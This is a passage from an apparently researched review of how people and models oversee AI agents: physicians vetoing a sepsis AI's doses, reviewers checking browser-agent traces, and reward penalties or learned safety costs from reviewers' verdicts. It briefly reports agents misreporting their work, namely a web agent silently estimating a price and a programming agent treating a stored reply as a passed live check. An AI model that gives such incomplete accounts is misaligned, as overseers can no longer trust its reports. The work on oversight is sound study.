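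Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for senior physicians. In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse made three scripted attempts to persuade the physician to change their decision. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, had intended to stop the dose but then let it through.

These are good results, but about 13 plainly dangerous doses would still have reached the patient if nobody else had intervened. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using such extreme doses may have inflated the share that physicians stopped. Physicians would presumably stop a smaller share of doses that were only somewhat too high.

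### What a rejection is worth

The 29 per cent rejection rate for safe recommendations matters more than it seems to, because in practice most of an agent's recommendations will be safe. If 1,000 of 10,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians rejecting at the rates in the experiment would stop 830 of the unsafe ones and 2,610 of the 9,000 safe ones. Of the 3,440 rejected recommendations, 76 per cent would be safe.

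If only one in a hundred recommendations is unsafe, reviewers stop 2,871 safe recommendations for every 83 unsafe ones, so 97 per cent of their rejections are mistaken. In the experiment, where a third of the recommendations were unsafe, about 41 per cent of rejections were mistaken.

A second opinion is of limited help. Suppose a recommended dose counts as unsafe only if two physicians independently reject it. If one dose in a hundred were actually unsafe, 92 per cent of the doses that both physicians rejected would be safe, and the pair would catch only 69 per cent of the unsafe ones.

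The calculation assumes that physicians reject the same shares of safe and unsafe recommendations however common the unsafe ones are, which is doubtful. A physician who sees a dangerous dose only once a month may come to trust the system and reject fewer safe recommendations, and probably fewer unsafe ones too. The label "safe" is also debatable, because nobody knows the best dose for a given patient with sepsis. The physicians' own prescriptions for the same patient varied widely, even before they saw any advice.

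A developer who labels every rejection "unsafe" and trains the agent on those labels could penalise it mostly for acceptable doses. The agent might then learn to undertreat, which can be fatal in sepsis. Reviewers should give a reason with each rejection so that the developer can separate "this would harm the patient" from "I would have given a little less".

### Where the physicians looked

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, analyses these recordings by counting fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, so they did notice that something was wrong.

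They did not clearly turn to the explanations for help. The screen offered four kinds:

- how much higher the system rated its dose than the alternatives, based on Q-values
- the change in the patient's short-term risk of death that the system predicted
- the five measurements that had influenced the recommendation most
- the three past examples that had influenced it most

The physicians fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, but with only 19 participants this difference could be due to chance. They also did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice. Afterwards they rated the explanations as fairly useful, 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations.

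Nagendran and colleagues conclude that explanations did not clearly protect reviewers from bad advice. However, each patient's explanations were identical whether the dose was safe or unsafe, so they could not have revealed a dangerous dose. An explanation that exposes the system's actual mistake might still help, for example by showing that a recommendation is based on six past patients.

These physicians also judged advice during care, with the patient in front of them and their own prescription already written, whereas an auditor reviews recorded decisions. An auditor can take her time, read the notes and compare similar cases, as Ji and colleagues did. But she can't examine the patient, and she may know how the case ended, which can bias her verdict. This experiment doesn't show whether her detection rate would be higher or lower than 83 per cent.

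### Checking the work of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model may browse dozens of web pages and run its own code before it answers. It leaves a trace, which is a log of its plans, actions and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in such traces. Each study had twelve participants from a large technology company, and the agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser.

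In the first study, participants used the agent for three errands and could correct it as it went. They ended up with a wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a Hawaiian pizza and in five of ten attempts to collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site. The hardest errand was to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts failed. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

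The second study compared three ways of condensing a finished trace. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text cited the relevant screenshots, and a specification listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement met. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the cited text and 65 per cent with the specification. Each design was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's approach looked reasonable. The approach frequently was reasonable, but the agent had made an error in carrying out one step, and the flowchart did not show that error.

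For the third study, the team added the specification to the full trace and linked every requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
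| Average confidence when they missed one (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface improved accuracy by two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. They also rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace but none with the new interface, which accounts for the whole improvement. Participants therefore found errors faster with the new interface but did not find more of them, and those who missed an error were more confident that the answer was right than with the ordinary trace.

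The ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers wrote them by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. A display built this way makes the agent's mistakes look independently checked. The participants were also not safety experts, and they judged whether an answer was correct, which is usually easier than judging whether conduct met a standard.

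Longer runs make the evidence harder to find. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, measured this using language models as the reviewers. One of their tests uses 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. The model reads the session up to that point and has to flag the decision and cite the evidence for it. On average, three models cited at least one correct piece of evidence 67 per cent of the time in the shortest third of the sessions and 42 per cent of the time in the longest third.

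Sun and colleagues then reorganised the log before the model read it. Their method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, cuts the log into numbered pieces and groups together what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported back. Fixed rules do the sorting, so no language model can invent a step. With this arrangement, the figure for the longest sessions rose to 53 per cent, and all eight models improved on this measure across the full set. However, one model cited correct evidence in 58 per cent of sessions, up from 54, but described the decision itself slightly less well.

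Sun and colleagues also built the method into Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, a check of the connection to an online service had passed, but the record contained only a stored reply from an earlier request, so the agent had never tested the live connection. Codex reported this to the user only when it used the method. The other four cases had the same result, but five chosen examples don't give a success rate, and they did not measure whether human reviewers reach better verdicts with the reorganised record. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had also linked claims to their evidence, and their participants still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers.

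## Turning expert hazard rules into reward penalties: a sepsis treatment system

A physician who rejects a dangerous dose protects one patient, but to change what the agent recommends for other patients, its developers have to turn her objection into something a training program can calculate. A team from Imperial College London and the University of York did this with the AI Clinician, the sepsis system that Ji and colleagues had copied for their inspection of simulated patients.

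### The original agent

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained an agent on hospital records, so it never experimented on patients. A clustering algorithm assigned the measurements at each four-hour step to one of 750 states. In each state the agent chooses one of 25 actions, which combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressor. It receives a reward only at the end, +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies.

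The team used the records to estimate how likely a patient in each state was to move to each other state after each action. They then used an algorithm called policy iteration to find the actions with the highest expected reward. The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. When the team tested it on records from other American hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses had matched its recommendations. This is limited evidence for the policy, because patients who received other doses may have been sicker to begin with.

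*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) sharply criticized mainly the method for estimating how well patients would have done under a policy that nobody had followed. The method gives the most weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. By this measure, a policy of giving no drugs beat the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. Jeter and colleagues argued that an agent could score well simply by differing from the doctors on patients who were likely to die, since those deaths would then barely count against it.

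They also objected that the reward covers only survival, so the agent gets no direct signal that low blood pressure needs treatment. In their re-creation of the system, the agent recommended nothing for hours while a patient's mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) was below the recommended 65 mm Hg.

The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), answered a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that the re-creation used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. They added that one patient's chart proved little, and that this patient's own doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours. They defended the survival reward, arguing that treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term can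 make long-term survival worse. They also stressed that the system was a proof of concept and far from ready for use on patients.

The complaints about the re-creation are fair, but the reply is less convincing on the no-drug policy. The developers say this policy scored well because the method judged it only on the healthiest patients, who had received no drugs. They thereby concede that the method can compare two policies using very different patients. They argue that their agent is unaffected because it recommends plenty of vasopressors, but this shows only that it differs from the no-drug policy, and its own score could still be distorted.

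### Four hazards

The later safety work used AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from York. Developers first identify how the whole system could harm someone in its intended setting. They derive requirements for the machine learning component from each hazard, then collect evidence that it meets them, from data selection through training and testing to deployment. If the evidence is insufficient, they change the model.

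According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Yan Jia, a safety researcher at York, noticed during this process that the agent had no fixed rules to prevent obviously dangerous decisions. The team could not simply take such rules from an existing standard, because experts disagree about the right doses in sepsis. The team's clinicians therefore looked for extremes they considered dangerous whatever the ideal dose might be. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) described four scenarios, covering too little and too much of each drug, and checked them against 984,269 decision points in the Boston records.

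| | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Decision points with this condition | Clinicians took the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 (3.0%) | 15,630 times (54%) |
| B | Arterial pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose (over 0.65 µg per kg a minute) | 118,869 (12.1%) | 2,986 times (2.5%) |
| C | Arterial pressure at most 55, venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 (0.07%) | 356 times (54%) |
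| D | Arterial pressure at least 75, venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose (over 240 ml an hour) | 9,409 (1.0%) | 3,517 times (37%) |

All pressures are in mm Hg. Venous pressure means central venous pressure, which is measured in a large vein near the heart. Festor and colleagues admit that it is a poor guide to whether a patient needs fluid, but the records contained nothing better.

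The last column casts doubt on the claim that these decisions are obviously dangerous, because doctors made them more than half the time in scenarios A and C. Festor and colleagues found that the patients affected in scenario A tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, a chemical that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. The doctors may have accepted low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, some of the decisions labelled unsafe were sound.

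### One patient, with and without the penalty

Festor and colleagues put the scenarios into the reward by subtracting 30 points whenever a recorded decision met one of them:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - 30\,h(s,a)$$

Here r is the original reward, and h is 1 if action a in situation s meets a scenario and 0 if it doesn't. They then retrained the agent with Q-learning, which goes through the recorded steps one at a time and adjusts the Q-value of the action the doctor took:

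$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r' + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which combines the reward just received with the value of the best action in the next situation, s′. The learning rate α sets how far each step moves the estimate, and γ makes later rewards count slightly less.

Suppose a patient's arterial pressure is 50 and the doctor gives no vasopressor and 10 ml of fluid an hour, which meets scenario A. The numbers here are invented. The agent currently values this decision at 40 and the best action in the next situation at 50. The parameter α is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. The original reward for the step is 0 because nobody knows yet whether the patient will survive.

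Without the penalty, the new value is 40 + 0.1 × (0 + 49.5 − 40) = 40.95. With it, the new value is 40 + 0.1 × (−30 + 49.5 − 40) = 37.95. If a low dose of vasopressor has a value of 39 in the same situation, the penalty changes the agent's recommendation from almost no treatment to the vasopressor.

The agent's reward is 200 points higher when a patient survives than when the patient dies, so, ignoring the discount factor γ, the 30-point penalty offsets a 15-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival. If the agent estimates that an unsafe decision raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, it will still recommend it. A block would prevent it from recommending that decision regardless of the estimate.

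Penalties also add up over a stay. Again ignoring γ, a patient who survives after seven penalised steps scores 100 − 210 = −110, which is worse than the −100 for a patient who dies after none. Tomilin and colleagues' complaint about penalties applies here, because someone has to decide how much breaking a rule counts relative to losing a patient. Festor and colleagues chose 30 by trial and error because it was enough to change the policy. They did not base it on how much harm the decisions do, and they used the same penalty for all four scenarios.

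### What the retraining changed

| | Unsafe decisions | Share of 984,269 decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original agent | 20,079 | 2.04% |
| Retrained agent | 18,929 | 1.92% |

Retraining with a penalty removed 1,150 unsafe decisions, or about 6 per cent of the original agent's total. Festor and colleagues report a reduction of 12 per cent, but that figure compares the retrained agent with the clinicians. More than half of that difference existed before retraining.

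(The clinicians' counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions may meet two scenarios, or one of the figures may contain a slip.)

Scenario A accounts for about 70 per cent of the clinicians' unsafe decisions, so the totals are a poor measure of the other three scenarios. The retrained agent did recommend low doses of vasopressor more often, as one would expect if it had learned to treat low blood pressure.

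The penalty was worth 15 points of survival but removed few unsafe decisions, possibly because the retrained agent still used the 750 states. All patients in a state get the same recommendation, but their blood pressures differ. If a fifth of the untreated patients in some state had a pressure below 55, the average penalty for leaving patients in that state untreated would be 6 points, not 30, and the agent might well still recommend no treatment. Smaller states would help, but each would contain fewer patients to learn from.

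The retrained agent also used a different algorithm, Q-learning instead of the 2018 agent's policy iteration. If Festor and colleagues compared the new agent with the unchanged 2018 version, some of the 6 per cent could come from the change of algorithm.

### Whether the new agent is safer

The retrained agent does better on four rules, but those rules were already in its reward, and Festor and colleagues counted its unsafe decisions in the same patient records they had used for training. An agent could pass this test by treating patients with a pressure of 54 and neglecting those at 56.

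Festor and colleagues acknowledge that no clear threshold defines low or high blood pressure. They compared the original agent with the clinicians across a range of thresholds, and the agent made fewer unsafe decisions in every scenario except C, where the difference was not statistically significant. The exact cut-off is therefore less of a concern, but no cut-off can account for a patient's other illnesses. For example, doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose after a brain haemorrhage, and a high dose given for this reason would count as unsafe under scenario B.

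The four scenarios also leave out hazards that any intensive care doctor would recognise. Festor and colleagues mention one, the rapid infusion of fluid into a patient with heart failure. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) redesigned a different sepsis agent to reduce another, sudden changes in the vasopressor dose. None of the four rules would catch such a change, because none compares the current dose with the previous one.

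Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalties made the agent safer without substantially harming its performance, based on estimated policy values of 99.5 for the original agent, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. But the first two values come from different rewards. The retrained agent's score includes the penalties, so it would probably be lower even if just as many patients survived, and Festor and colleagues themselves say a drop was to be expected. The 9.5-point difference could come entirely from the penalties or partly from additional deaths, and these figures don't show which.

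The values are also implausible as survival estimates. A score of 99.5 on a scale from −100 to +100 would mean that about 399 patients in 400 survived. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues put mortality in the Boston data at 22.5 per cent, which would give the clinicians a score of roughly 50, not 0. The estimates are therefore poor evidence that the retrained agent, which had not treated any patients, would keep as many alive.

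Festor and colleagues describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient, and they left AMLAS's stages on data management and deployment for other work. Their description seems right, since the study shows that clinicians' objections can become a reward term that moves the policy in the intended direction, though not very far.

### The system since 2022

In 2018 Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* announced plans to try the system in British hospitals and commercialise it. The hospital work began with a study in "shadow mode", in which the agent processes patients' data but the doctors on duty don't see its recommendations. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* records a favourable ethics opinion for this study in January 2022. The study planned to enrol 15 patients, according to the trial directory DecenTrialz's *passive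 evaluation in operational environment of the ai clinician decision support system*.

A second study was to run the agent in real time at the bedside in four London intensive care units. Doctors would answer the same question as the physicians in the simulated ward, about stopping the recommended dose. Syfrah (2023), another trial directory, lists the study's status as unknown, with a planned finish of June 2023 and no updates since February of that year. Neither study appears to have published results. The simulated ward can't provide the missing evidence about the agent's recommendations, because the researchers wrote the ones used there themselves.

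Other researchers have moved on to newer methods. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) includes the AI Clinician among its older baselines. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, describes a study that tested whether the agent could transfer to emergency departments, where late diagnosis and large differences in treatment limited its usefulness.

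The agent's lead developer has raised a more basic doubt about such systems. For some frail patients, sepsis is part of dying. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* that current models can't tell these patients from those who could recover. They add that past records count every death as a failure, which pushes models towards more aggressive treatment.

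The penalty for scenario A could make this worse. When doctors have rightly stopped trying to raise a dying patient's blood pressure, the rule labels their decision unsafe, and the penalty trains the agent to give vasopressors. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude such patients from the data but say that some will have remained.

### Fitting a decision tree to bad decisions

Clinicians could write the four rules because they knew what they were looking for. Sometimes an expert can recognize a bad decision but can't say exactly what makes it bad. For these cases, Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, propose asking the expert only for labels and having a program find the rule from them.

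Experts label pairs of situation and action as desirable or undesirable. A learning algorithm then fits a decision tree to these examples. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in one of the two labels. The developers choose what the questions can be about, such as the average of several readings, so that people can follow the tree. Experts read the tree and correct any wrong patterns it has learned. During retraining, the program runs every decision through the tree. If the tree labels a decision undesirable, the program multiplies a positive reward by a factor between 0 and 1, or divides a negative reward by that factor. With a factor of 0.1, a reward of 10 becomes 1 and a reward of −2 becomes −20.

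Carmel and Katz tried this on three agents. Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data, sometimes slowed down when the network was almost clear. A traffic-light agent gave a green light to empty lanes while other lanes were jammed, and an agent playing the game Snake turned away from an apple when nothing blocked the snake's path.

| | Pairs labelled undesirable | Pairs labelled desirable | Fall in undesirable behaviour | Average reward |
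|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 11,000 | 11,000 | about 60% | Same or higher |
| Traffic lights | 14,000 | 82,000 | 89% | Higher |
| Snake | 3,500 | 18,000 | 93% | About 1.5% lower |

These reductions are far larger than the AI Clinician's 6 per cent, but the tasks were easier. The three agents could learn by trying different actions, while the AI Clinician had only a fixed set of records. Slowing down on a clear network or giving a green light to an empty lane also lowered the agent's own reward, so in those two cases the reward and the penalty discouraged the same behaviour.

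The experiments also did not test the method's main promise, because Carmel and Katz labelled the pairs with criteria they had written themselves. For Aurora, one criterion was that the ratio of data sent to data received stayed below 1.2 in all ten of the latest readings. The tree learned thresholds of 1.195 and 1.2. This shows that a tree can recover a rule its makers already know, but an expert who judges by eye would be less consistent. Labelling Aurora's 22,000 pairs at ten seconds each would also take her about 61 hours.

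Multiplying the reward by a factor would hardly work for sepsis either, because the AI Clinician's original reward is 0 at every step until the end of the patient's stay. Carmel and Katz note that developers can add a term to the reward instead, and a fixed deduction like the 30 points would do. A tree fitted to clinicians' labels could then replace the four handwritten rules, and the clinicians could check its thresholds before anyone trained an agent on them.

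## Learning a safety cost from safe and unsafe verdicts

To fit their decision tree, Carmel and Katz needed a label for every pair of situation and action. An expert often can't give such labels because her verdict applies to a whole stretch of behaviour. A pavement inspector who watches the delivery robot for two minutes may be sure that the trip was unsafe without knowing which of several hundred small movements made it unsafe. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to work out a cost for each step from verdicts on longer stretches.

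*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proposed Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). The method is meant for cases where developers know the reward and the limit on total cost, but not the cost function. For a self-driving car, the reward could be a short journey time, but a cost function that covers every aggressive lane change and risky overtaking manoeuvre is much harder to write.

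### One round of training

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program records the trajectories.

2. The program picks out the trajectories that contain enough situations the reviewer hasn't seen before.

3. The reviewer watches a whole trajectory and then judges it in segments of equal length. She labels a segment unsafe if the agent gets into an unsafe situation at any point in it. Chirra and colleagues chose this strict rule because they expected less consistent verdicts if reviewers had to count violations or decide for themselves how many were too many.

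4. The program trains a classifier on all the verdicts so far. For each step (a situation and the action taken in it), the classifier estimates the probability that the step is safe. A step with a probability below one half costs 1, and any other step costs 0.

5. The program applies these costs to all the new trajectories, including those nobody reviewed, and updates the policy. The next round then begins.

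The update uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which sets the penalty for an unsafe step. Training maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, and the program adjusts λ during training. Suppose the robot may take at most two unsafe steps per trip. While it averages six, λ rises, which increases the penalty until the policy takes fewer unsafe steps. When the average drops below two, λ falls again. The developers of the sepsis system had to find their 30-point penalty by trial and error, but with this method they would only have to set the limit.

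### Why long segments cause trouble

The reviewer judges segments, but the classifier has to judge steps. Under the strict rule, a segment is safe only if every step in it is safe. If $p_t$ is the estimated probability that step t is safe, then for a segment of k steps

$$P(\text{segment safe}) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p_t$$

The standard approach adjusts the estimates until the reviewer's actual verdicts become as probable as possible. This works for short segments. If every step has a 0.99 probability of being safe, a ten-step segment has a probability of about 0.90, but a 500-step segment has a probability of only 0.99^500, or about 0.007.

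So a classifier that rates every step as almost certainly safe rates the whole segment as almost certainly unsafe. If the reviewer labels the segment unsafe, her verdict matches the prediction, and the classifier learns almost nothing about which step made it unsafe. When Chirra and colleagues tried this approach, the gradients (the signals used to adjust a neural network) soon vanished or exploded.

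Their solution is a surrogate loss, an easier quantity to minimise in place of the original one. The original calculation for an unsafe segment uses the probability that at least one step is unsafe, $1-\prod p_t$. RLSF replaces it with the probability that all of them are, $\prod (1-p_t)$. As a description of a trip this is plainly wrong, since one collision doesn't make every second of the trip a collision. But the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the loss splits into separate terms for each step:

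$$L = -\sum_{\text{steps in safe segments}} \log p_t \;-\; \sum_{\text{steps in unsafe segments}} \log (1-p_t)$$

In effect, every step gets the label of its segment. This mislabels many harmless steps as unsafe, and RLSF relies on those steps also appearing in safe segments. Chirra and colleagues prove that the surrogate loss is never smaller than the original loss, so reducing it also limits the original.

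If a step occurs g times in safe segments and b times in unsafe ones, its share of the loss is −g log p − b log(1 − p). This is lowest where g/p = b/(1 − p), which gives

$$p = \frac{g}{g+b}$$

The estimate is the safe count divided by the total count. Suppose the robot waits at a kerb once in each of 11 segments, and the reviewer labelled 8 of those segments safe and 3 unsafe. The estimate is 8/11, or 0.73, so waiting there has a safety cost of zero.

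Suppose a quiet street leads to a crowded market. The street appears in 2 safe segments and 5 unsafe ones, which are unsafe because the robot bumped into somebody in the market a minute later. The estimate is 2/7, or 0.29. The classifier marks the street as unsafe, although nothing went wrong there, and the robot learns to avoid it.

More trips or shorter segments should make such errors rarer, but only segments of a single step rule them out. (A perfect reviewer would have labelled any segment with an unsafe step unsafe, so even one safe segment would prove the street harmless. The cut-off at one half ignores this, but it also tolerates a reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes.)

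### A guarantee that depends on the reviewer

Chirra and colleagues prove that any policy within the limit on the learned cost is also within the limit on the true cost. A truly unsafe step never occurs in a segment labelled safe, so g is 0, which makes the estimate 0 and the step's learned cost 1. The classifier can therefore err only by marking harmless steps as unsafe, so the learned cost is never lower than the true cost.

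The proof assumes that the classifier reaches the exact solution and that every step has occurred in the reviewed segments. A neural network trained on a limited sample satisfies neither condition fully. The proof also assumes that the reviewer never overlooks anything. Suppose the robot cuts in front of a cyclist in seven segments, and the reviewer misses it in four of them. The estimate for that step is 4/7, or 0.57, so its safety cost is zero and the robot can cut in front of cyclists any number of times without penalty.

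Occasional misses do less damage because, with enough verdicts, the classifier still marks a step as unsafe if the reviewer catches it more than half the time. The intensive care physicians, who failed to stop 17 per cent of the dangerous doses, would meet this threshold. The people who checked Magentic-UI's answers, who missed 11 of the 24 wrong ones, would only just meet it. If reviewers hardly ever notice a certain kind of danger, collecting more of their verdicts won't help.

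Overestimates of the cost can also persist. Chirra and colleagues point out that when the learned cost of a situation is too high, the agent avoids it, so the reviewer gives no new verdicts that could correct the error. Underestimates are easier to correct because the agent keeps getting into the situation and the reviewer sees it again. On one task, the team raised the cost limit to offset the agent's caution. The reward improved, but the guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the classifier's overestimate, which nobody knows in advance.

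### Showing the reviewer only what is new

Reviewers can't watch every trajectory, so RLSF selects novel ones for them to judge. The classifier is most likely to be wrong about situations reviewers haven't judged, and the policy keeps reaching new ones as it changes.

A robot's sensor readings almost never repeat exactly, so RLSF uses SimHash to give similar situations the same code. It counts how often each code has appeared in reviewed trajectories and treats a situation as novel if its code has a count of zero. RLSF sends a trajectory to the reviewer if it contains at least a set number of novel situations. The paper's pseudocode prints the opposite condition, apparently by mistake. Fewer trajectories qualify as training goes on, so the reviewer's workload shrinks automatically.

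The team compared novelty sampling with picking trajectories at random and with picking those the classifier is least sure about. It used about 1,950 trajectories on average. The other methods had a budget of 2,000 and did worse, whether they spread it evenly over the rounds or used most of it early. The results are averages over only three training runs.

RLSF can miss a dangerous action that the robot takes in a familiar situation. It judges novelty by counting situations and ignores the actions taken in them, because counting both made the results worse. If the robot has often waited at a kerb and one day rolls into the road from the same spot, that action doesn't count as novel, and the reviewer sees the trip only if what follows is unfamiliar enough.

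### Tests with a scripted reviewer

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks with simulated robots. In seven, the robot must never leave a permitted area or exceed a speed limit, and the reviewer gives one verdict on the whole run. The other four, called Goal and Push, allow a limited number of collisions with obstacles. These collisions are so brief that the team used a verdict for every step. The table compares RLSF's average over six training runs with the best run of the same training algorithm given the true cost.

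| Task | One verdict covers | Reward, true cost known | Reward, RLSF | Violations, true cost known | Violations, RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 1,000 steps | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.16% of steps | 0.05% of steps |
| Point Circle | 500 steps | 45.3 | 36.4 | 0.4% of steps | 1.9% of steps |
| Point Goal (limit 40) | 1 step | 26.2 | 24.7 | 34.2 per run | 35.1 per run |
| Point Push (limit 35) | 1 step | 6.0 | 2.7 | 26.1 per run | 30.5 per run |

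RLSF reached about 80 per cent or more of the comparison run's reward in seven of the 11 tasks. This is a good result, particularly for tasks like Walker2d, where a single verdict covers a thousand steps.

The learned cost also worked for a different robot. The team used the cost function learned from a simple robot called Point to train a four-legged robot called Doggo, with no further verdicts. On the Goal task, Doggo had a reward of 1.20 and a cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 and 40.9 when it trained on the true cost. If this holds outside simulators, a shop that replaces its delivery robots might not need to repeat the whole review.

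However, a script gave all of these verdicts, not a person. It labelled the segments using the true cost from the simulator, so it never missed a violation. Like Carmel and Katz's experiments, these show only that the method can recover a rule somebody already knew. The script also made the per-step verdicts possible. In Point Goal, the program selected an average of 7,892 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, or almost 7.9 million verdicts. Chirra and colleagues say that experiments with people would be valuable.

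### TraCeS: when the limit is unknown too

RLSF treats every step as either safe or unsafe in itself and requires a known limit. Some standards don't fit these assumptions. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car leaving its lane to avoid a pothole, which may be fine at low speed but unacceptable at high speed in bad weather. A reviewer can often say that a trip exceeded her tolerance even if she can't put a number on it.

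In TraCeS, the reviewer judges at checkpoints, for example every 20 steps, whether the run so far has been acceptable. The method assumes that later good conduct can't undo a violation, so she only has to mark the first checkpoint at which the run is no longer acceptable.

A neural network with a memory then reads the run step by step and keeps updating $P_t$, the probability that the run is still acceptable after step t. The cost of a step depends on how far it lowers this probability:

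$$c_t = -\ln \frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}}$$

If a swerve lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.38, its cost is 0.92. If the next second lowers the probability only from 0.38 to 0.37, the cost of that second is 0.03, even though the run has probably already failed. Because the network's estimate also depends on what came before, the same swerve can have a low cost early in a trip and a high cost after several other swerves.

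The probability for a whole run is again a product over its steps, but TraCeS fits this product directly, unlike RLSF. Early checkpoints probably help because they give the network short products to learn from. Low and colleagues also pretrained the network on existing data and capped the cost of any single step.

The developers specify what share of runs should be acceptable instead of setting a cost limit directly. Low and colleagues used 90 per cent, which TraCeS converts into a limit of −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, on the average total cost of a run. This limit is stricter than requiring an average probability of 0.9 that a run is safe. If nine runs in ten have a probability of 1 and the tenth has 0.01, the average probability is just over 0.9. But the tenth run costs 4.6, so the average cost is 0.46 and the policy exceeds the limit.

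Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks with a true cost limit of 25, which they hid from the method. The average cost stayed below 25 in all 12. RLSF, which needs to know the limit, could run on eight of the tasks and exceeded the limit on one.

| Task | Reward, TraCeS | Reward, RLSF | Cost, TraCeS | Cost, RLSF | Runs reviewed, TraCeS | Runs reviewed, RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
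| Car Circle 1 | 17.4 | 14.3 | 11.3 | 33.8 | 4,005 | 7,479 |
| Point Circle 1 | 43.2 | 41.9 | 16.2 | 1.6 | 5,830 | 3,244 |
| Ant | 2,885 | 2,221 | 19.5 | 5.8 | 4,657 | 9,036 |
| Walker2d | 2,211 | 2,798 | 24.1 | 0.3 | 5,735 | 15,227 |

TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of the eight shared tasks and needed fewer reviewed runs on six of them. But RLSF often stayed much further below the limit, which a safety reviewer might prefer.

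With only 1,000 reviewed runs per task, the average cost of TraCeS stayed below 25 on every task. But on one task the mean was 22.1 with a standard deviation of 17.7 across eight training runs, so some of them must have ended above 25. TraCeS did less well with sparse or wrong verdicts. When the reviewer judged only the end of each run, the cost on Half Cheetah rose to 50.8, even with 5,000 reviewed runs. On Hopper, flipping 5 per cent of the verdicts at random raised the cost to 33.9. Low and colleagues call the method robust to moderate noise, which fits their other three noise tests better than this one.

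They also ran a small test with a human annotator, who watched a simulated two-legged runner, Half Cheetah, and labelled a run as a violation if the robot fell over within 150 steps. Each method learned from 100 labelled runs in each of three training sessions, with the ordinary reward switched off. The annotator then judged ten new runs per session without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed upright in 20 of 30 runs (66.7 per cent) with TraCeS and 15 of 30 (50.0 per cent) with RLSF. The difference could easily be due to chance, and judging whether a robot has fallen over takes no expertise. Neither method has yet been tested with experts judging conduct against a professional standard.

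### Criteria that a language model applies

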